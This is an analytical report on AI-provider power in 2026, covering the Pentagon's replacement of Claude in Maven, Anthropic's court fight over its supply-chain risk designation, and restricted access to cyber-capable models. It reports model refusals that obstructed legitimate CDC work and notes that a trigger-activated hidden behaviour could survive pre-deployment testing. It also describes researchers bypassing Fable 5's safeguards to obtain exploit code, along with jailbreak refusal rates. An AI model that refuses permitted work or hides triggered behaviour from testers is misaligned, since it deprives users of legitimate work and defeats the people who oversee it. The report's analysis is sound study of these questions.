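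That description covers two kinds of dependence. If engineers used Claude to write some of Maven's code, that code will keep running after Claude is removed. But if a workflow sends documents to Claude and waits for an answer, it will stop until someone connects another model, which may need different prompts. For example, a workflow might ask for a list of vehicles' map coordinates and pass it to another program. If the new model adds a sentence before the list, the program may crash, and engineers will notice at once. It is more dangerous if the model leaves out every tenth vehicle, because the workflow will still appear to work.

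Accounts differ on how long the change took. Emil Michael told Vincent in September that Palantir had finished the Maven work "months ago". If that means at least two months, the work was done by about 10 July, at most 133 days after the order. Some users moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

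The BBC's sources make Michael's account look optimistic. They said that the department was still using Claude in late September for intelligence work and for military operations against Iran. They also said that Claude had been embedded in Maven, but did not say that it was still running there then. Both accounts could be true if other classified tools kept Claude for longer. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days past the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It gave the same statement to MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The end date is still uncertain, given Michael's remark in November about using Claude outside "war activities".

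Replacing the model took between a few weeks and seven months, depending on the unit and on which account is correct. Even seven months is much less than Saunders estimated. The war may have sped up the approvals, and the Pentagon was already negotiating with the other providers when the dispute began.

Sankar says that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users choose among them when they build applications (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). In February, sources told Axios that Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement for Claude (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). By September, Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster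 than both. His claim is plausible because the replacements had improved since February, though he had every reason to make it.

Sankar also says that the change had no operational impact. Some people outside Palantir describe it less favourably. Circlo reports that some staff went back to analysing data by hand in Excel and that Pentagon programmers were frustrated at losing Claude's coding tool, though this concerns the department as a whole, not Maven specifically. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

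Palantir, as the integrator, is very probably harder to replace than the model provider, although nobody has measured the difference. The military replaced the model during a war but has never tried to replace the platform. The nearest precedent is Google's exit in 2018, when Palantir could take over quickly because the project mostly labelled drone footage and few people depended on it. Today a new integrator would have to reproduce the data model, the connections and the workflows before anyone could switch, whereas several companies sell models that accept the same documents and do roughly the same work.

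The Pentagon moved to end its dependence on Anthropic but committed itself further to Palantir. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael warned Hegseth early in 2026 about being "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative," referring to Anthropic. Feinberg signed the memo making Palantir's Maven permanent ten days after Hegseth set the deadline for removing Claude.

Palantir benefits when models are easy to swap. Sankar says that the ability to choose and switch models has driven the company's commercial growth. Easy switching weakens the model providers, but customers still need Palantir to connect whichever model they choose. Palantir also knows more than the providers about how their models are used. After US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's ruler, in January 2026, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI.

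Even so, Palantir could not easily coerce the Pentagon by threatening to withdraw, because the US government is its largest source of revenue and losing it would hurt the company badly. Karp has also warned that technology companies which "screw the military" could bring about "the nationalization of our technology". Palantir is more likely to exercise its power through what it charges when contracts are renewed and which features it builds first.

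### One integrator and its critics

Speed is the main argument for a single integrator. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that then oversaw Maven, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly uses about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell of 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

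Critics can also cite these figures. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Sankar's lone planner would spend about 14 seconds on each strike. Other people may well review the targets before and after, and nobody says that units work at the maximum rate for long. Even so, a 14-second human approval is a weak check on the software's list.

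The second argument is that a shared system gives everyone the same intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says Maven gives troops a unified view of intelligence from many sensors. Some allies use it to share intelligence with Washington. Separate systems would bring back the problem of one headquarters not knowing what another had seen. But a mistake in a shared record also reaches everyone, and there may be no second system to check it against.

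Even with a single integrator, it can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, as the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, suggests. Bloomberg reported that the strike had killed at least 123 children. It also reported that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar called that account inaccurate, said that human error was likely and deferred to the final report, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir says it has since added AI agents to check a step in the process that the company does not run. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether the strike had involved Claude.

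Sankar compares liability to that for a car, where the maker is responsible for a defect and the driver is responsible for running it into a neighbour's house. The comparison is harder to apply when one company makes the engine, another builds the dashboard and a third party drives using the dashboard. Palantir did not join the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies promised internal controls and external auditors. Sankar said the accord was for companies that make models, and that nobody had asked Palantir to join.

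Toh and Mullins object more to who owns the software than to the software itself. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, especially the data systems that models learn from, while still buying commercial technology where it makes sense. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. The number of connections and workflows described above supports their complaint that the military has little freedom to move to better platforms. But they would have to show that a government-run data layer could keep up with Palantir's, and the Pentagon's record of building its own software gives some reason to doubt that it could.

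In Britain, a parliamentary committee has called reliance on a few American technology companies an "unacceptable point of weakness". The British government is reviewing Palantir's contract with the National Health Service, which has a break clause in 2027. If ministers use it, they will learn how long it takes to replace Palantir in hospitals, which may not show how long it would take in a war.

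## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven over a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the military use the model for two purposes, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had broken the law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation based on much the same facts.

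In the lawsuits, both sides had to put on record what control a model provider keeps after it delivers a model. Most of that evidence appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A court can grant summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial, when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter.

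### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

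The Pentagon accepted both bans for about two years. During that time, its counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared the company to support top-secret projects. The government's records contain no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, in a memo with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

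That provision lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, so the limit changes when the law does. Anthropic's terms added a limit set by the supplier, which Wei and Shu call policy injection.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans on different grounds. On surveillance, Anthropic held that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for it. A rule that lets analysts read public posts, for example, may have been written on the assumption that they could read a few hundred a day, whereas a model could read all of them. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A buyer can accept the weapons argument fairly easily, because a manufacturer usually knows the limits of its product. The surveillance argument is about what the law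 ought to say, on which a software company has no special authority.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans did not block any use it planned, and the dispute was over who decides how the military may use Claude.

One proposal did concern operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the bans but wanted the department to call the company in real time to get one. Michael later described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself. But Michael had a point, because a commander who needed an exception in the middle of the night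 would have had to wait for someone at the company to respond.

### The ultimatum and what followed

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

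He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. But they were consistent as bargaining tactics, because Anthropic would lose either the department as a customer or control over its terms if it refused.

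On 26 February Amodei published his refusal, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

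A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred a caterer at an army base from using Claude to plan menus. An analysis in Just Security argues that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his legal authority, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic.

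Michael's four-page memo, which contains the government's entire rationale, is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed designations under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) states in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

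Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the Friday of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the company's models from its systems by the end of the following week.

### What Anthropic could control

The government said Anthropic could control the model through remote access after delivery, future updates, and limits trained into it. The evidence for each of these three kinds of control is very different.

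Michael's main argument in the memo was that Anthropic might use remote access to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration of 17 March, he called it reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no way to reach it, so it cannot see the prompts, change the model or turn it off.

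The government produced no evidence against this. Michael's next declaration, a week after the last, did not repeat the claim, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Anthropic therefore had no way to shut off Claude Gov on the Pentagon's own systems, unlike Starlink's owner, who could decide where Ukraine's drones had a connection.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy in Claude Gov. The public version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The California court therefore called the policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude Gov to search Americans' messages,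 Anthropic would not have known unless somebody told it. Microsoft was in a similar position with Unit 8200's archive.

After the government gave up its claim about remote access, its lawyers argued that Anthropic could use updates to "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". But Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model before they approve it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, including the department's planned uses, and compare its answers with baselines and with what people would say. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon decides when to install the new version. The government also said it was auditing its existing Claude software for tampering, but it never claimed to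 have found any.

The California court concluded that nothing the government had submitted showed that these tests would miss a vulnerability. This is a finding about the evidence in a lawsuit, and it does not establish that the tests are good enough. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, and testers try 500 of them. The chance that they see no refusal at all is

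0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so they would more likely than not approve the model without noticing the fault. With 3,000 requests the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. A behaviour that appears only after a secret signal could survive far more testing than that.

Michael's worry about updates was therefore a reasonable engineering concern, but it applies to every model provider. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

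The government's strongest argument concerned limits trained into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and a model trained this way may refuse some requests, even on a sealed network.

The government's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some of the agency's requests in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The California court found nothing in the record to indicate that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or careless, or that the CDC disliked the solution. The commercial model has real-time safeguards that Claude Gov lacks, and the court's account does not establish whether those safeguards or the model's training caused the refusals. The incident shows that a supplier's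 safety measures can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war. The court's order describes no case of Claude Gov refusing a military task.

### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the US government exclude a supplier from contracts on security grounds. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that define the risk differently.

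In 2010 Congress passed the law that became section 3252 of Title 10, fearing that suppliers might put malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The law applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. It defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

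Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it. Agencies had rarely done so, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq (2026).

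Two other law firms have described the D.C. Circuit's ruling at length, in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two courts came down as follows:

| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
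| Hostile intent | Necessary, and nothing suggested that Anthropic had any | Not necessary |
| Anthropic's control | No access after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new model | Enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon had shown that none would do |
| Advance notice | The Constitution required it | Its absence was harmless |
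| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No link between the speech and the exclusion |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings are compatible on hostile intent. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive.

The wording of section 4713 partly supports each side. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something as hostile as sabotage, because it ends a list that begins with that word. Lawyers often read lists this way. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" is at least defensible, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

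Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the designation was unlawful because section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a risk, but it probably omits a "not", since that view would have given her little reason to dissent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had also sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

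The two courts also described what seems to be the same incident differently. Besides the CDC refusals, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The California court described the incident much more mildly, saying that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor that supports military operations. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the legality of the use, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop it, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The California court's description fits the question Anthropic put to Palantir after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, though the order does not name the operation or the vendor.

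The disagreement about procedure is harder to explain by the wording of the laws. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's documents repeated the phrase without discussing any such measures. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract.

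Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, has its own safeguards. Before acting, an agency head must normally get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers and give notice of it. The law makes an exception for an urgent national security interest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute. The court added that Anthropic had a chance to respond, though its answers changed nothing.

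Urgency is a weak excuse for not waiting to hear Anthropic's answer. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months, until the end of summer, during a war. Removing the model gradually was plausibly safer than removing it at once, but if Claude was safe enough to use for that long, the department could surely have waited a week. A week might have been enough, because the main risk in the memo was remote access, and Anthropic could have explained immediately that it had none.

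The courts directly contradict each other on free speech. Both accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected and that the government had taken action against it. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the statements and the action, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The court had already attributed the designation to a refusal by Anthropic in its 8 April order declining to suspend it, which is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

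The California court based its finding of retaliation largely on the government's own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in a post, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Timing alone cannot show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's friendly email of 4 March is also mixed evidence. It suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the contract than about punishing a critic, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But an official who considered Anthropic a potential saboteur would hardly have been so close to signing a contract with the company.

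The majority's finding of "no causal connection" goes too far, given the memo's remarks about the press. It would have been easier to defend a holding only that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic anyway. Even that is difficult to reconcile with the government's argument in California that Anthropic might tamper with its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If signing the contract would not have removed the risk, the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

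### Does training a model count as manipulating it?

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Mondaq's summary, the majority still concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations. Ordinary training, safety measures and contractual limits can therefore count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function it needs.

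Read literally, this covers every model provider. OpenAI, Google, xAI and the developers of open-weight models also train their models and decide what those models should refuse. Two judges made remarks about Claude that are true of any large language model. At the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao, the third member of the panel, called it "a fundamental black box".

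The law's definition so does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one, and the secretary is left to decide. Section 4713 does require the risk to be significant, and the majority also considered whether milder measures were available. These conditions could have narrowed the law's reach, but the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe reports that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

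The government's best reply was to tell the court that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a combat operation. A refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage whether or not the developer meant harm, so a law that covered only malice would miss much of the danger. Unlike its rivals, Anthropic had also announced that it objected to certain military uses. A buyer might reasonably think such a company's values more likely to affect its model than those of a company that had agreed to any lawful use.

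This is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one for barring other contractors from using Anthropic's. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers do not deal adequately with a model inside another company's product, as Claude was in Maven. The California court replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned this problem and that existing rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to firms that the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that the ordinary version of Claude is one. The government's concern about subcontractors therefore has some merit, even though the government raised it late.

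Most of the case against the ruling concerns how a government could use it. The California court warned that if a secretary could apply the label to suppliers he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust, the limits in section 3252 would mean nothing. The court's objection also applies to section 4713 as the majority reads it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff to a war zone without protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off a government that did not pay. The logistics example is not very convincing, since refusing to send staff does not manipulate a product or the information on it. The cloud example is more convincing because suspending an unpaid account denies the government a working system, and a cloud company, unlike Anthropic, has the technical means to do so.

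The ruling may also encourage providers to hide the limits they build into their models. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it opposed and why, and the majority treated those objections as part of the evidence against it. A provider that signed the contract and trained the same limits into its model without disclosing them would have attracted less attention. A hidden limit is more dangerous to soldiers than a declared one, because soldiers cannot plan around a limit they don't know about.

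### Who had the stronger position

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit and raised all of its arguments again. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, noting that the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

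Both rulings apply in the meantime. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252 and the related orders of other agencies. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. A defence contractor can generally still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, such as payroll. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do before the exclusion applies broadly.

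The state was stronger in the confrontation itself. The military reportedly kept using Claude through the Iran war until it had replacements. Anthropic never tried to cut off access in the meantime, and could not have done so because the Pentagon already held working copies of the model. It therefore had little of the withdrawal leverage that Wei and Shu describe. Trump had also threatened prosecution if the company refused to cooperate.

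The government could also hurt Anthropic through its other customers. More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated billions in lost business, including between half and all of its defence-related revenue, but the estimate assumed bans that the California court suspended after 27 days. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the following months. In April the D.C. Circuit had described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

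But Anthropic kept its two bans, and the Pentagon never got Claude without them. The quality of Anthropic's models also gave the company some protection, since a supplier can apparently survive being called a threat to national security if the government wants its product. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's order, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

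Hegseth could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic because other companies were ready to sell him models on his terms. If Claude had been the only model good enough for classified work, he could only have threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. He never invoked the Defense Production Act, so neither lawsuit tested whether the government could use the act to make a company supply a model for purposes the company had refused.

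## Who may use Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A model provider also has power over organisations that have never been its customers, because it decides who gets a new model first. In 2026 this mattered most for models that find software flaws. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose who could use it. In September OpenAI did much the same with the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

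### Why it matters who gets the model first

Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on software that other people wrote. All of it contains mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. A model that finds these flaws is as useful to criminals who want to exploit them as to engineers who want to repair them. If engineers get the model a few months earlier, they may repair the flaws before criminals look for them, but if criminals get it first, a hospital may learn of a flaw only when its computers stop working.

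Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for sharing Mythos Preview, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also found a flaw in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since repaired both. OpenAI points out that many open-source projects have only a small team with little time or money. Their maintainers may therefore gain more from early access than a large company with its own security staff.

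The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic was limiting access. In April the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had done this before. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI. With only ten attempts each, the newer version would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But it also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, so the improvement is probably real.

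The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the April tests did not show that the model could reliably break into a well-protected network. A small hospital with old computers and no security staff resembles the simulated network more than a large bank does. The hospital was therefore probably at greater risk from the model, but Anthropic gave the bank access first.

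### Anthropic's first 200 organisations

On 7 April Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use. The named partners include one bank and no hospital or utility.

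Anthropic chose partners whose systems make up a large share of those that attackers worldwide can reach. This approach makes sense for widely used software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits without using Mythos. The approach works less well for a control program that a water company wrote for itself, or a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

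Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a water company serving half a million people would have little chance of admission.

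Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

The new members were based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic did not name them and has published no list of excluded countries. In April it had named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks and argued that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Organisations in those four countries therefore very probably could not join. Most other states probably had no member either, though many of them use software that members maintain.

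The US government was involved from the start. Anthropic was discussing the model's cyber abilities with officials when it launched the programme, and it worked with the government for several weeks before the June expansion. Anthropic does not say in its announcements whether officials proposed or rejected anyone.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely and restrict only some of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating the company had never given before. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a web page file.

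OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI would not name the organisations, and its announcement did not give the number of testers or a way to appeal. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of its security programme, once it was confident that the model's limits were well adjusted.

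A hospital could therefore use Astra for its paperwork but not for advanced tests of its own network. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security staff were already getting high refusal rates from other leading models.

These limits can also be bypassed. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model that should catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

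### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic tried a similar split, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

The government's order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone worldwide.

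Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

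If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic wanted to sell its product again, and officials had some reason to worry about a safeguard that had failed within days, whatever this failure revealed. Members of Congress from both parties wrote on 18 June to demand the order's legal justification, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power.

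Customers mostly had to fall back on older models. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, recorded when the replies stopped on 12 June and he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. That model and Anthropic's other older ones stayed available throughout, according to Remote OpenClaw (2026). Some researchers signed open letters demanding Fable 5's return. There is little evidence of what businesses did, but few can have built much around a model that had been on sale for three days. The same order a year after launch would have disrupted them far more.

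Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer to regain access than some US organisations did. The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over its other partners, both domestic and international. A foreign power company could have met all of Anthropic's requirements in June and still lost the model because of a US government decision, much as Planet Labs' customers lost their satellite images of Iran.

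### Wider access in the autumn

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Mythos 5.1 became available in all three tiers of the new programme. Its help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms:

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
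|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

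The tiers differ greatly in what the model will do. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each with each set of safeguards. Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

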